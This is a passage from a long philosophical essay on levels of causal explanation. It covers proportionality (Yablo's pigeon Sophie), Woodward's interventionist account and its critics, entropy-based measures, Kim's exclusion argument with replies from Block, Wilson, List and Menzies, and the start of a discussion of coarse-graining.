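To recognise an adder in a chip, an experimenter has to know which quantities to vary and which to ignore. The philosopher Stephen Yablo raised a similar problem about a simpler system in *Mental Causation* (1992). He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. Someone shows the pigeon, whom later writers call Sophie, a scarlet paint chip, and she pecks. We could say she pecked because the paint chip was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was coloured.

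"Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson chip. "Coloured" isn't specific enough, because she would have ignored a blue one. "Red" contains enough detail to account for the pecking and no more, and Yablo calls such a cause proportional to its effect.

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) describes Suzy throwing a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 metres per second would have broken it. The proportional explanation is that she threw the rock faster than 3 metres per second. Like the 0.71-inch limit for the peg, this threshold is useful to anyone who wants a different result.

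It seems too strict to hold, as some philosophers do, that only proportional causes are causes. It is safer to treat proportionality as one way explanations can be better or worse, and to accept that "she pecked because the chip was scarlet" is true. Blanchard discusses an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober in which a quantity Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X was 3, we can surely say that Y was 6 because X was 3, without mentioning 22.

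### Woodward's interventionist account

The philosopher James Woodward built proportionality into a general theory of causal explanation, which he set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and later papers. The theory starts with variables, which are anything that can take at least two values. Here the cause variable could be the colour of the chip, with the values "red" and "not red", and the effect variable could be whether Sophie pecks.

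An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines that value, and affects the outcome only through that variable. Painting the chip blue would be an intervention on its colour, as long as the smell of the paint doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks. One variable causes another if, in some background circumstances, at least one intervention on the first would change the second.

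To explain a single event, we need a true causal claim and the actual value of the cause variable. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives the example of Andrew, who sneezes in direct sunlight. We explain his latest sneeze by saying that direct sunlight makes him sneeze and that he was in direct sunlight. We can also infer that he wouldn't have sneezed in the shade, which answers a what-if question. For Woodward, an explanation is better if we can use it to answer more such questions. The other values of the effect variable serve as the contrast class.

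Two explanations of the same event can cite different causes or describe one cause at different levels. Franklin-Hall illustrates this with a car crash. The wet road and the driver's anger are separate causes, because the road could have been wet with a calm driver. But "the car was going 50 miles per hour" and "the car was going over 30 miles per hour" describe one cause at different levels, because a car can't travel at 50 without exceeding 30.

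Woodward uses several criteria to choose between levels. One is proportionality, which he divided into two requirements in a 2010 paper. An explanation should accurately convey when each value of the effect would occur, and it should not distinguish between values of the cause that make no difference to the effect. Another criterion is stability. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change, as the link between dense traffic and jams does.

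A third criterion, conditional irrelevance, is the most exact. Let A be a macro variable, X the micro variable that fixes it, and E the effect. We write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x. The micro detail is irrelevant, given A, if any two micro values x and x′ that realise the same value of A satisfy:

Pr(E | do(X = x)) = Pr(E | do(X = x′))

The macro variable must also matter, so at least one change in A has to change the probability of E. Sophie meets both conditions:

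| Shade (micro) | Colour (macro) | Chance that Sophie pecks |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Red | 100% |
| Crimson | Red | 100% |
| Orange | Not red | 0% |
| Cyan | Not red | 0% |

As long as the chip stays red, replacing scarlet with crimson changes nothing. Now consider a second pigeon with less training:

| Shade (micro) | Colour (macro) | Chance that the second pigeon pecks |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Red | 80% |
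| Crimson | Red | 50% |
| Orange | Not red | 20% |
| Cyan | Not red | 20% |

The percentages come from an abstract example in Gebharter and Eronen's *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (2023). The condition fails for this pigeon because changing the chip from scarlet to crimson lowers the chance of a peck by 30 percentage points, even though the chip stays red. The question "How likely is she to peck if we make the chip red?" has no single answer. If both reds are equally common, the average is 65 per cent, but no chip in the table gives that chance. The lower level is therefore the right one here, and a good explanation has to mention the shade.

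We don't need to distinguish every shade, though. Orange and cyan have the same effect, so a variable with the values "scarlet", "crimson" and "anything else" would satisfy the condition. The right level for the second pigeon lies between the two columns.

In Sober's examples, the micro detail is irrelevant in this sense for the peg but not for the smoker.

Exact irrelevance is probably rare outside such simple cases. Gebharter and Eronen point out that the condition fails even if a mental state has a 70 per cent chance of causing another when one brain state realises it and a 69 per cent chance when a different one does. We can allow small differences, but then we have to decide how small, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

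### Scarlet or cyan, and other awkward variables

Franklin-Hall argues that these criteria can't pick out the explanations scientists actually give. She distinguishes the letter of proportionality from its spirit, and reads the letter as requiring each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" passes this test, but so does one with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan", because Sophie pecks at scarlet chips and ignores cyan ones. The test therefore gives us no reason to prefer the first variable.

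We can construct a variable like this for any event that has a cause. We describe the actual cause in as much detail as we like, and pair it with one equally detailed alternative that would have prevented the event. Proportionality, taken literally, therefore can't help us choose between levels.

The obvious complaint about "scarlet rather than cyan" is that it leaves out crimson, green and every other colour. Franklin-Hall suggests that people who appeal to proportionality also want the cause variable to cover all the ways in which the effect, or its absence, could come about. She calls this the spirit of proportionality. It favours red over scarlet-or-cyan, but it can also favour a broader explanation over red. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, a part of the brain. Then the best explanation would be that she received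 at least one of four stimuli: red, food, a tickle or electrical stimulation.

This explanation covers more possibilities but gives almost no idea of what happened. Franklin-Hall says such lofty explanations cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia" (hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen). She makes the same point about an ecologist who explains a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. To follow the spirit of proportionality, the ecologist should say instead that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

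Stability might seem to help, because the long list depends on more background conditions than red does. Sophie needs light to see a red chip, and she may need moving air to smell food. The best explanation could then be the one that balances covering many possibilities with depending on few conditions.

Franklin-Hall replies that we can write the conditions into the variable. Its first value would be "a red chip in good light, or food in moving air, or …", with every other necessary condition added. The relationship would then hold whatever the background conditions, and the variable would cover every case. But the explanation would amount to "Sophie was in one of the situations in which she would peck." It resembles Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

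She argues that the trouble arises because interventionists accept almost anything with two values as a variable. They could restrict variables to natural properties or, as the philosopher John Campbell suggests, to ones that people can currently manipulate. She is wary of the first proposal because philosophers would probably identify the natural properties by copying the choices scientists already make, and of the second because the right level of explanation would change whenever somebody invented a new instrument.

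### Exhaustive and exclusive values

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, thinks a modest restriction is enough. A variable's values should be exhaustive, so that the variable must take at least one of them, and exclusive, so that it can take at most one. "Scarlet" and "cyan" are not exhaustive, because a paint chip could be beige or olive green.

Whether a set of values is exhaustive depends on which possibilities are relevant. McDonald imagines a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips. If Sophie could have seen only chips from this factory, "scarlet" and "cyan" are exhaustive, and "because it was scarlet" is a proportional explanation after all.

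McDonald uses this dependence to defend ordinary causal claims. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but eating the leaves would have killed him too. Critics conclude that drinking hemlock was not proportional to his death, although everyone calls it the cause. McDonald answers that we normally assume he would have taken the poison only by drinking it. The alternative to drinking hemlock is then taking none, so the cause is proportional. This supports the ordinary claim, but it may make proportionality too easy to achieve, because we can make very many causes proportional if we may narrow the possibilities whenever a claim looks too specific.

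Exclusive and exhaustive values do not by themselves rule out Franklin-Hall's long list. The values "at least one of these things happened" and "none of them happened" meet both requirements, because exactly one of them must be true. McDonald therefore needs the stronger rule that things which could occur together belong in separate variables, though McDonald presents it as a restatement of exclusivity. The chip can be red while someone tickles Sophie, so colour and tickling need separate variables. The chip can't be scarlet and crimson all over at once, so those shades can be values of the same variable.

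### What the long list leaves out

Woodward and Blanchard explain why we should keep colour, tickling and food separate. Woodward's reply, as Blanchard reports it, concerns the general causes of pecking. If the three are separate variables, we can draw an arrow from each one to pecking. The diagram then shows that a blindfold would stop colour from having any effect but leave the other two arrows intact. If we combine the three causes into one variable, the diagram has only one arrow and we lose this information.

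Blanchard's reply concerns the single peck. Nobody had tickled or fed Sophie, so she wouldn't have pecked if the chip had been blue and everything else had stayed the same. We can learn this from the explanation that cites red, but not from the long list, which leaves open that she pecked because of a tickle. In that case, a blue chip would have made no difference. We can infer from the list only that she wouldn't have pecked if nothing on it had happened.

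Moving from "scarlet rather than cyan" to "red rather than not red" doesn't lose information in this way. A cyan chip is not red, so we can still infer that it would have prevented the peck. We also learn that a green chip would have prevented it and a crimson one would not. Blanchard concludes that covering more possibilities is clearly an improvement only when the added possibilities are alternatives to the ones already covered, as one colour is to another. An interventionist can therefore prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the long list to red.

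He needs a further principle, which he calls Specificity, to show that the list is a worse explanation than red. Under this principle, an explanation should not include possible causes that could not have been changed to prevent the event. There was no tickling to stop, so tickling should not be on the list. Similarly, if there was no bomb, "a fast rock or a bomb broke the window" is a worse explanation than "a fast rock broke it".

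This seems to answer the main objection, including the version in which Franklin-Hall includes the background conditions in the variable. That variable combines the colour of the chip, the light and the state of Sophie's eyes, which can all vary separately, so we can't learn from it that changing the colour alone would have been enough.

A reviewer of Blanchard's paper found a harder case. Someone wants to walk around four islands, cross every bridge exactly once and finish where she began. This is impossible if any island has an odd number of bridges. Suppose two islands do. "At least one island has an odd number of bridges" looks like a good explanation, but according to Specificity it is too vague, because it doesn't identify the islands.

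Blanchard accepts this result. He thinks someone who doesn't know which islands have an odd number of bridges doesn't fully understand why this particular walk is impossible. But he adds that the explanation must still include the general fact, because removing a bridge from each odd island could leave the other two with odd numbers. He also separates this question from the general one of why some sets of bridges allow such a walk and others don't, which the general fact answers by itself. Similarly, he thinks a full list of causes is a good answer to "Why do pigeons peck?" but a poor answer to "Why did this pigeon peck just now?"

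### Removing every detail that makes no difference

Michael Strevens reaches moderately abstract explanations by a different method in *Depth* (2008). We start with a detailed causal model from which the event follows, then remove details or make them less precise for as long as the event still follows. With Suzy's rock, we can drop its colour and replace "3.8 metres per second" with "more than 3 metres per second". The threshold can't be any lower, because a slower rock might not break the window.

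Blanchard objects that a rule to remove whatever is unnecessary goes too far. A red chip wasn't necessary either, since a tickle would also have made Sophie peck. If we replace "she saw red" with "she saw red, or someone tickled or fed her", the peck still follows. On its own, the rule therefore leads to Franklin-Hall's long list.

Strevens blocks this step by also requiring a model to be cohesive, which means roughly that all the situations it covers must produce the event through similar causal processes. A tickle and a red chip work through different nerves, so one cohesive model can't cover both.

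Strevens's requirement and Blanchard's can give different results. Suppose Sophie also pecks at green chips, because she mistakes them for peas. Red and green are alternative colours of one chip, so by Blanchard's standard "red or green" is a better explanation than "red", even when the chip she pecked at was red. By Strevens's standard, "red" is better if her training and her taste for peas work through different processes. Blanchard's answer is more useful to someone who wants to prevent the peck by repainting the chip, since green paint won't help, while Strevens's is more useful to someone who wants to know how this peck came about. Strevens also has to decide how similar two processes must be, whereas Blanchard only has to ask whether two things can occur together.

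### Measuring proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen replace these judgements with numbers. Their measures use entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If Sophie is as likely to peck as not, the entropy of the effect, H(E), is 1 bit. The mutual information I(C; E) is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when we learn which value an intervention has given to the cause C. H(C, E) is the uncertainty about the cause and the effect together. They define:

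- proportionality = I(C; E) / H(C, E)
- specificity = I(C; E) / H(E)

Specificity in this sense, which differs from Blanchard's principle, is the share of our uncertainty about the effect that learning the cause removes. Proportionality also falls when the cause variable contains unnecessary distinctions, because they increase H(C, E) but not I(C; E).

Suppose that the four shades in the tables are equally common. Learning the shade removes all our uncertainty about whether Sophie will peck, which is 1 bit, but the shade itself has an entropy of 2 bits. Its proportionality is therefore 1/2. "Red or not red" has an entropy of only 1 bit and also removes all the uncertainty, so its proportionality is 1. The table below adds a variable that is too coarse, "warm or cool", which puts orange with the reds:

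| Pigeon | Cause variable | Proportionality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie | Shade | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sophie | Red or not red | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sophie | Warm or cool | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Second pigeon | Shade | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Second pigeon | Red or not red | 0.09 | 0.16 |

For the second pigeon, "red or not red" is slightly more proportional than the shade, but we can predict her behaviour better if we know the shade. Gebharter and Eronen argue that specificity is the better guide to how many what-if questions we can answer, and that proportionality is irrelevant to this.

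They also show that a macro cause can never be more specific than the micro cause that fixes it. Anyone who knows the shade knows whether the chip is red, so learning the colour can't remove any uncertainty that remains once they know the shade. The two are equally specific when conditional irrelevance holds, as it does for Sophie. By this standard, a macro explanation can be as good as a micro one but never better.

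Woodward has moved to a similar position. In a later version of proportionality, he drops the rule against unnecessary distinctions and judges an explanation only by how fully it shows the ways the effect depends on its causes. By that standard, a complete list of shades that states which ones make Sophie peck does as well as "red", so using the macro variable is optional.

We still have to choose the variables before we can apply these measures. If we distinguish 1,024 equally common shades instead of four, and half of them are red, the proportionality of the shade falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although Sophie has not changed. And if we consider only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable "scarlet or cyan" scores 1 on both measures, just as "red or not red" does. So Franklin-Hall's first problem remains until we specify the range of possible colours.

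### What depends on the choice of variables

Once we have chosen an effect, a set of variables and a range of possibilities, the facts determine whether the micro detail is irrelevant. If an experimenter found that Sophie ignored crimson chips, for example, the explanation that cites red would be wrong, whatever we wanted to know.

The choice of effect depends on our interests. If a camera photographs the chip and we want to explain the exact colour in the picture, the difference between scarlet and crimson matters again. The range of possibilities also depends partly on us, because we decide whether to ask about chips from one factory or about chips in general. But we can't invent the range. If the factory also sells green chips, someone who considers only scarlet and cyan will answer some questions about its chips wrongly or not at all.

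Whether the choice between micro and macro explanations is a matter of taste, as Sober claims, depends on what someone already knows. If they know only that the chip was scarlet and that Sophie pecked, learning that she pecks at anything red gives them new information about what would have happened with other chips, whatever their taste. But if they already have the full list of shades and her response to each, the word "red" only makes the list shorter. In that case, Sober seems to be right that no fact makes the shorter version a better explanation, though most people will find it easier to use.

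Proportionality also has a limit, which Franklin-Hall points out. It helps us choose between coarser and finer descriptions of the same cause, but not between an explanation and a fuller one that includes the mechanism. For example, we can explain why a car sped up by saying that the driver pressed the pedal, or we can add a description of how the engine parts passed the effect along. On Woodward's theory the fuller account is always better, because we can also use it to work out what would happen if a part failed. Sophie's owner can keep her from pecking at the furniture knowing only that she pecks at red things. But if she stops pecking at red chips, a vet will need to know about the nerves between her eyes and her brain.

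## If the physics is already sufficient, can a higher-level cause still do anything?

A vet who traced the signals from Sophie's eyes to her neck muscles would find, at every stage, a physical cause sufficient to produce the next. If those causes were enough to make her peck, it is hard to see what a higher-level cause, such as her recognising that the chip was red, could add. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, best known from his book *Mind in a Physical World* (1998).

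Suppose a woman is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. Wilson finds six premises in Kim's argument. Two of them, that macro states are real and that they depend on physical states, are common ground for anyone who believes in weak emergence. The conflict is among the other four:

1. Macro causes have effects. The woman's thirst makes her arm move.
2. Macro causes are distinct from physical causes. Her thirst is not identical to the state of her brain.
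3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so far as it has a cause at all. This is causal closure.
4. Effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.

The movement of her arm is a physical effect, so by closure some state of her brain was enough to cause it. Her thirst also caused it, and her thirst isn't that brain state. The movement therefore had two causes, and the same reasoning applies to everything anyone does. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is two rocks that hit a window at the same instant. Such cases can happen, but it would be bizarre if every human action were one of them.

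The problem remains even if macro causes have only macro effects. Suppose the woman's thirst causes only a desire for water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that desire depends on a later state of her brain, which the earlier brain state was enough to produce. The earlier state therefore produced the desire too, so the desire also has two causes.

### What it costs to drop a premise

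Someone who drops the first premise is an epiphenomenalist. On this view thirst accompanies the brain state but has no effects, so nobody has ever had a drink because they were thirsty. Dropping closure leads to strong emergence, for which there is little evidence.

Kim drops the second premise and identifies thirst with a physical state. The difficulty is multiple realisation. If thirst is a certain state of human neurons, an octopus with a very different nervous system can't be thirsty in the same sense.

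Kim argues that we can't give up the remaining premise, the fourth, because overdetermination would violate closure. If one of the two rocks had missed, the other would still have broken the window. Similarly, if thirst and the brain state were both sufficient causes, thirst would have moved the arm even without the brain state, and the movement would then have had no physical cause.

Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replies with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If the brothers had eaten different food for the previous ten years, with the same kinds of molecules but not the same individual ones, their bodies would have consisted largely of different molecules. The strangling would still have killed Abel, but through different molecules. So when we imagine away the actual physical cause, another physical cause may take its place, and we don't have to imagine the macro cause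 acting without one.

Block also questions why two sufficient causes should compete. He argues that if there are causal laws at several levels, we can't add up the causal work each cause does. Those who think the causes compete may be assuming that we can, and that two sufficient causes would therefore do twice the work needed. Block's argument seems right, but defenders of macro causes still have to explain how the two causes are related. Thirst and its brain state occur together every time, unlike two rocks that hit a window together by coincidence, so there must be some closer relation between them.

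### The gun and the distant cell

When thirst moves an arm, it also moves the molecules in the arm, so a macro cause has a micro effect. This is called downward causation. It can look circular because the thirst would seem to change the same brain state that it depends on for its existence.

Bedau points out that ordinary life is full of downward causation that nobody finds mysterious. A wave knocks down a sandcastle and flings a particular grain of sand aside, and the vortex in a draining bath makes a speck of dust spin. He gives a more exact example using the glider gun that fires every 46 steps and a single cell in the gliders' path, which he calls cell 17. When a glider reaches the cell, it is alive for four steps and then dead for 42, until the next glider arrives. (This slightly simplifies the pattern, because every cell a glider crosses also comes alive once more, for a single step,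 just before the glider leaves.) The gun, a macro object, causes the repeating pattern in one micro cell.

The effect comes later than the cause. If cell 17 is fifty cells along the diagonal from where the gliders form, the gun's present state affects it about 200 steps later, when the glider arrives. That state has no effect on the cells that make up the gun now. A gun can also affect its own cells at later steps, since its present arrangement is why a gun will still be there 46 steps later. But as Bedau says, it can at most change the conditions for its own survival, not the conditions from which it arose. The causation would be circular only if the gun caused the arrangement of its own cells at the same step.

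The delay removes the circularity but doesn't answer Kim, because the cells that make up the gun, together with the rule and the empty grid around them, are also sufficient for everything that later happens to cell 17. Bedau answers that the gun is just those cells in that arrangement. When the gun acts, each cell affects its neighbours, they affect theirs, and this continues until cell 17 changes. The macro cause consists of these micro causes, so the two can't compete. The gun also can't break the rule for cells, because it works only through that rule.

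This answer denies the premise that the macro cause is distinct from the physical one. Kim could say that Bedau has accepted reduction. Bedau would agree about what exists and what causes what, since he claims autonomy only for macro explanations.

Even if the gun and its cells are one cause, we can still ask which of its properties matter to the effect. Block borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a singer shatters a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the shriek's pitch and loudness, not because of what the words mean. The question is whether being a gun is more like the loudness or the meaning.

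Being a gun seems to matter in a way that the meaning of what the singer sang does not. The glass would still have broken if the singer had shrieked nonsense at the same pitch and volume, but cell 17 would almost certainly not have switched on and off every 46 steps if the cells had been a random jumble. To justify this distinction, we need an account of when a property matters, and the fact that the gun consists of its cells doesn't provide one.

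### A subset of the powers

Wilson explains this in terms of powers, by which she means only what a property enables a thing to cause in certain circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass.

The thirsty woman's brain state has many powers, such as starting her arm moving and producing a scanner trace that a slightly different brain state would not. Her thirst has the first power but not the second. Wilson's condition for weak emergence is that, on a given occasion, the macro property has some but not all of the powers of the physical property it depends on, and no others (its powers are a non-empty proper subset of the physical property's).

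When two rocks hit a window, two separate powers act on it, but when the woman reaches for the water, only one power is at work, and it belongs both to her thirst and to her brain state. Wilson compares this with a plane and its wheels, which both cause the runway to be touched. She therefore accepts that the movement has two sufficient causes, and rejects the fourth premise as too sweeping. The second premise still holds because the brain state has powers that thirst lacks, and one thing can't both have a power and lack it.

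Kim's supporters can reply that this is reduction in disguise. Perhaps thirst isn't identical to the full brain state but is identical to some other physical property that has just the right powers. Wilson considers several candidates:

- Thirst might be one component of the brain state, as being red is a component of being red and round. She answers that a component is more basic than the combination it belongs to, whereas thirst depends on the brain state.
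- Thirst might be the property of being in brain state 1, or brain state 2, or any other on a long list. She answers that having this property on a given occasion is just a matter of being in one of the listed states. It would then have all the powers of that state and not merely some of them.
- Thirst might be physical because it follows from the physical laws and conditions. She answers that it leaves out details, such as the spin of particles, that the laws of physics need in order to apply. A property that omits them doesn't belong to the physical level, even if it follows from facts that do.

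The last answer matters most, because a critic could propose a coarse property, such as "enough neurons in this region are firing", that sounds physical and has fewer powers than the exact pattern of firing. Wilson could reply that this is a higher-level property described in the vocabulary of neuroscience. The disagreement is then partly about what to call physical.

Another objection is that thirst still adds nothing, because the brain state can cause everything that thirst can. Wilson accepts the premise but denies that a cause has to contribute anything extra. On her view, thirst is distinctive because the woman would still have reached for a drink if a different brain state had realised her thirst. This is a claim about what would have happened, so Wilson's account ultimately relies on counterfactuals, which other philosophers make central.

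### Making sure that something does the work

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in papers from around 1990, concede more to Kim. They hold that a macro property can be relevant to an effect without producing it. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks when the water inside it boils. Some molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond, and that collision starts the crack. The water's temperature doesn't break the bond itself, but at boiling point there are so many fast molecules that one of them was practically certain to do so, much as one of the hundred foxes was practically certain to catch the rabbit.

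Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation. A running computer program ensures that some suitable electrical event will occur, though the program itself doesn't push electrons around. Thirst likewise ensures that the brain will be in one of the many states that make an arm reach for water, and the state the brain is actually in produces the movement.

If "cause" means "produce", this means giving up the first premise and keeping the other three. It gives up less than epiphenomenalism usually does, because we can still explain the woman's action by her thirst and expect the explanation to hold in similar cases. We can also prevent flasks from cracking by turning down the heat, without identifying any molecule.

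The weak point is the contrast between ensuring an event and producing it. A molecule's speed and mass depend on the particles inside it. If temperature's dependence on molecules means that it only ensures a suitable collision, then the molecule's speed also seems to only ensure a suitable event among its particles. Only properties at the lowest level, if there is one, would produce anything.

### The cause as the difference-maker

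List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, dispute the principle behind Kim's argument. In their formulation, it states that if a macro property supervenes on a physical property that is causally sufficient for some effect, the macro property can't cause that effect. They argue that whether this is true varies from case to case, because a cause has to make a difference. F makes a difference to E if two conditions hold:

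- If F were present, E would occur.
- If F were absent, E would not occur.

We judge each condition by the possibilities most similar to what actually happened. If several are equally similar, E has to occur in all of them or in none of them, depending on the condition. A sufficient cause can meet the first condition and still fail the second.

The scarlet color of Sophie's chip was sufficient for the peck, but it fails the second condition, because if the chip had not been scarlet, it might well have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked. The chip's redness meets both conditions. The cause is therefore the macro property (red) rather than the micro property (scarlet), which is the reverse of what Kim's principle implies.

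The result depends on the pigeon and on the alternatives:

| Case | Is red a difference-maker? | Is scarlet a difference-maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie pecks at any red, and the chip could easily have been crimson | Yes | No |
| Another pigeon pecks only at scarlet, and the chip could easily have been crimson | No | Yes |
| Sophie sees chips from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan | Yes | Yes |

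Suppose that a macro property M makes a difference to E, and that P is the physical property that realises M on this occasion. Among the nearest possibilities in which P is absent, there may be some in which something else realises M. If E occurs in none of these, or if no such possibilities exist, P makes a difference too. If E occurs in even one of them, P does not make a difference, and the macro cause excludes the micro one. List and Menzies describe the causal relation in this second case as insensitive to how M is realised.

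Proportionality can test which true explanation is better, whereas List and Menzies use difference-making to decide what counts as a cause at all. Many people will find their test too strict. The exact firing of the woman's neurons did move her arm, and it sounds wrong to say it wasn't a cause just because similar firing would have done the same.

Kim had a more basic objection to accounts of this type. He thought a cause must produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on it. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, reports that the most prominent objection to the exclusion argument is that it doesn't apply to some notions of causation, such as the notion that causation is simply a matter of what would have happened otherwise. Whether a higher-level cause does anything therefore depends largely on which notion we mean. If a gardener goes away and the plants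 die, most of us would say his failure to water them caused their death, although a failure doesn't produce anything. But if we ask what physically moved the arm, we are asking about production, and the neurons are a better answer than the thirst.

The account also changes what closure means. If a cause is a difference-maker, it is no longer obvious that every physical effect has a physical cause, because the exact state of the neurons may not make a difference to the movement. We can still say that every physical effect has a sufficient physical condition. But on this account a sufficient condition is not automatically a rival cause, and Kim's four premises contradict each other only if it is.

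### If there is no bottom level

Kim's reasoning seems to apply to neurons as well as to mental states. If the state of the neurons leaves nothing for thirst to cause, then the state of the molecules should leave nothing for the neurons to cause, and the state of the particles should leave nothing for the molecules to cause. Block describes this as causal power draining downwards. If there is a lowest level, only things at that level cause anything, so hurricanes and neurons never do. If there is no lowest level, nothing causes anything.

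Physics has not established that matter has a lowest level. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using this in court. The lawyer argues that, according to the exclusion argument, cancer causes death only if there is a lowest level. Since we don't know whether there is one, we don't know whether cancer has ever killed anyone, so his client owes nothing. We should obviously reject this defence, and Block concludes that we should also reject the principle that a sufficient cause at one level excludes sufficient causes at others.

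One of Kim's replies is that levels belong to objects. Socrates's pain, the state of his neurons and the arrangement of his particles are all properties of Socrates, so no causal power passes from him to anything smaller. Block grants this but thinks it helps Kim very little, because if the causal power of Socrates's pain belongs entirely to another of his properties, the pain still causes nothing.

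Kim's other, stronger reply is that causal power can't drain from a property to itself. Being water is the same property as being made of H₂O, so whatever H₂O causes, water causes. Kim thinks physiological and chemical properties are likewise identical to certain arrangements of smaller parts. The drain would then stop just below the mental level, because each level from there down would be the same as the next, described in different terms.

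Block answers that these identities fail when a property can have more than one physical basis. Jade can be either of two minerals, nephrite or jadeite. Diamond and glass are both rigid, but the atoms in diamond form a regular crystal and those in glass do not. Temperature also seems to have one physical basis in a gas and another in a solid. If rigidity can't be identical to both arrangements, Kim has to say either that it causes nothing or that it is two properties, diamond-rigidity and glass-rigidity.

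Kim favours splitting pain into separate kinds. He imagines a law, well confirmed in humans, that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. The law holds because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it to hold for Martians who are wired differently. He suggests that human pain and Martian pain may have no more in common than the two minerals called jade.

This is plausible for the Martians, but less so for rigidity. The conservation of angular momentum helps explain why a bicycle turns when its rider leans, and Block notes that the law applies to rigid bodies in the same way whatever they are made of. The material matters when a body bends or breaks, since crystals and glasses fail differently. But as long as the body stays rigid, splitting rigidity into two properties would give us the same law twice.

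The drainage argument doesn't refute someone who holds that every higher-level property is identical to a lower-level one, because on that view no causal power is lost. But such a person has to deny that rigidity and temperature are single properties. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument to show that thirst causes nothing must be ready to use it against temperature as well, so the problem isn't specific to minds.

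### Exclusion in causal models

More recent work restates the problem in terms of interventions. Woodward's theory seems to allow macro causes, since painting the red chip blue stops Sophie from pecking. But it also requires us to hold other relevant variables fixed while we intervene, so that we don't credit one variable with another's effect. Suppose a model includes both the chip's colour and its exact shade. We can't change the colour from red to not red while holding the shade fixed at scarlet. In 2009, the philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that on Woodward's original definitions this prevents any macro variable from being a cause.

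Woodward responded by changing the definitions so that an experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed any variable that must change when the macro variable does. This seems reasonable, because experimenters hold things fixed to avoid mistaking one cause for another. We can use odourless paint to find out whether Sophie is responding to the smell, but no experiment could separate the chip's being red from its being some shade of red, so there is no similar mistake to guard against. Baumgartner objected that the revised theory can't show that macro causes are real, because every experiment fits equally well with a model in which colour causes pecking and one in which only the shade does.

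Alexander Gebharter argued for exclusion in 2017 using Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows represent probabilistic dependence between variables. A micro variable P fixes a macro variable M, and he treats the link from P to M as formally like a causal arrow. As in Sober's argument that physics is complete, knowing M adds no information about the effect E once P is known. An arrow from M to E would therefore be redundant, so Gebharter removes it.

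The two dice are a useful test of this reasoning. Let P be the numbers on the dice, M their total, and E the number of squares a player moves. Anyone who knows that the dice show 3 and 4 learns nothing more about the move from hearing that the total is 7. But anyone who knows that the total is 7 also learns nothing more from hearing that the dice show 3 and 4:

Pr(E | P and M) = Pr(E | M)

We could just as well remove the arrow from P to E and keep the one from M, because the probabilities alone give no reason to prefer the micro variable in a case like this. They would if micro detail affected the outcome, as it does for the pigeon that pecks more often at scarlet than at crimson.

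*Levels of Explanation*, a 2024 collection edited by Robertson and Wilson, continues the debate. Brad Weslake defends macro causes within this framework in "Exclusion Excluded", and Vera Hoffmann-Kolss discusses mixed models, which contain variables from more than one level. Banning mixed models would avoid the difficulty, because colour and shade would never appear together, but it would also rule out any model of causation between levels. Robertson and Wilson give the examples of an atom whose decay sets off a nuclear explosion and a desire to type that makes someone's fingers move.

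A narrower rule would exclude a macro variable only from models that contain its base. It would let one model include both the decay of the atom and the later explosion, but not both the colour of the chip and its shade. We would then need separate models for the colour and the shade, and a way to tell whether both correctly described the same pigeon.

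## How can two descriptions of the same system be checked against each other?

A model of Sophie that uses colours and a model that uses shades can both be right only if they make the same predictions about when she pecks. To compare their predictions, we need to translate one vocabulary into the other, and a coarse-graining provides the translation.

A couple has two savings accounts that each pay 5 per cent a year. We can predict their total savings next year by adding the two balances and then increasing the sum by 5 per cent, or by increasing each balance by 5 per cent and then adding the results. Either way, a total of £100 becomes £105, however they split the money between the accounts.

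In symbols, let x be the micro state (the two balances), f the micro law (a year's interest on each account), c the coarse-graining (adding the balances) and F the macro law (a year's interest on the total). The two descriptions agree if, for every x:

F(c(x)) = c(f(x))

The left side is the result of coarse-graining and then applying the macro law. The right side is the result of applying the micro law for one or more steps and then coarse-graining. If the two sides are equal for every starting state, they stay equal over any number of macro steps, because the result of each step is a starting state for the next.

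Now suppose one account pays 2 per cent and the other 8 per cent. If the couple keep their £100 in the first account, they will have £102 after a year; if they keep it in the second, £108. The total starts at £100 in both cases, so no law that uses only the total can predict both results. Yet the total still supervenes on the balances. Supervenience therefore guarantees a coarse-graining c, but not a macro law F to go with it.

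A macro law can also be nearly right. "The total grows by 5 per cent" would be wrong by at most £3 in the first year, which might be good enough for planning a holiday. In a cellular automaton, where every cell is either on or off, we can require exact agreement.

### Blocks of two cells

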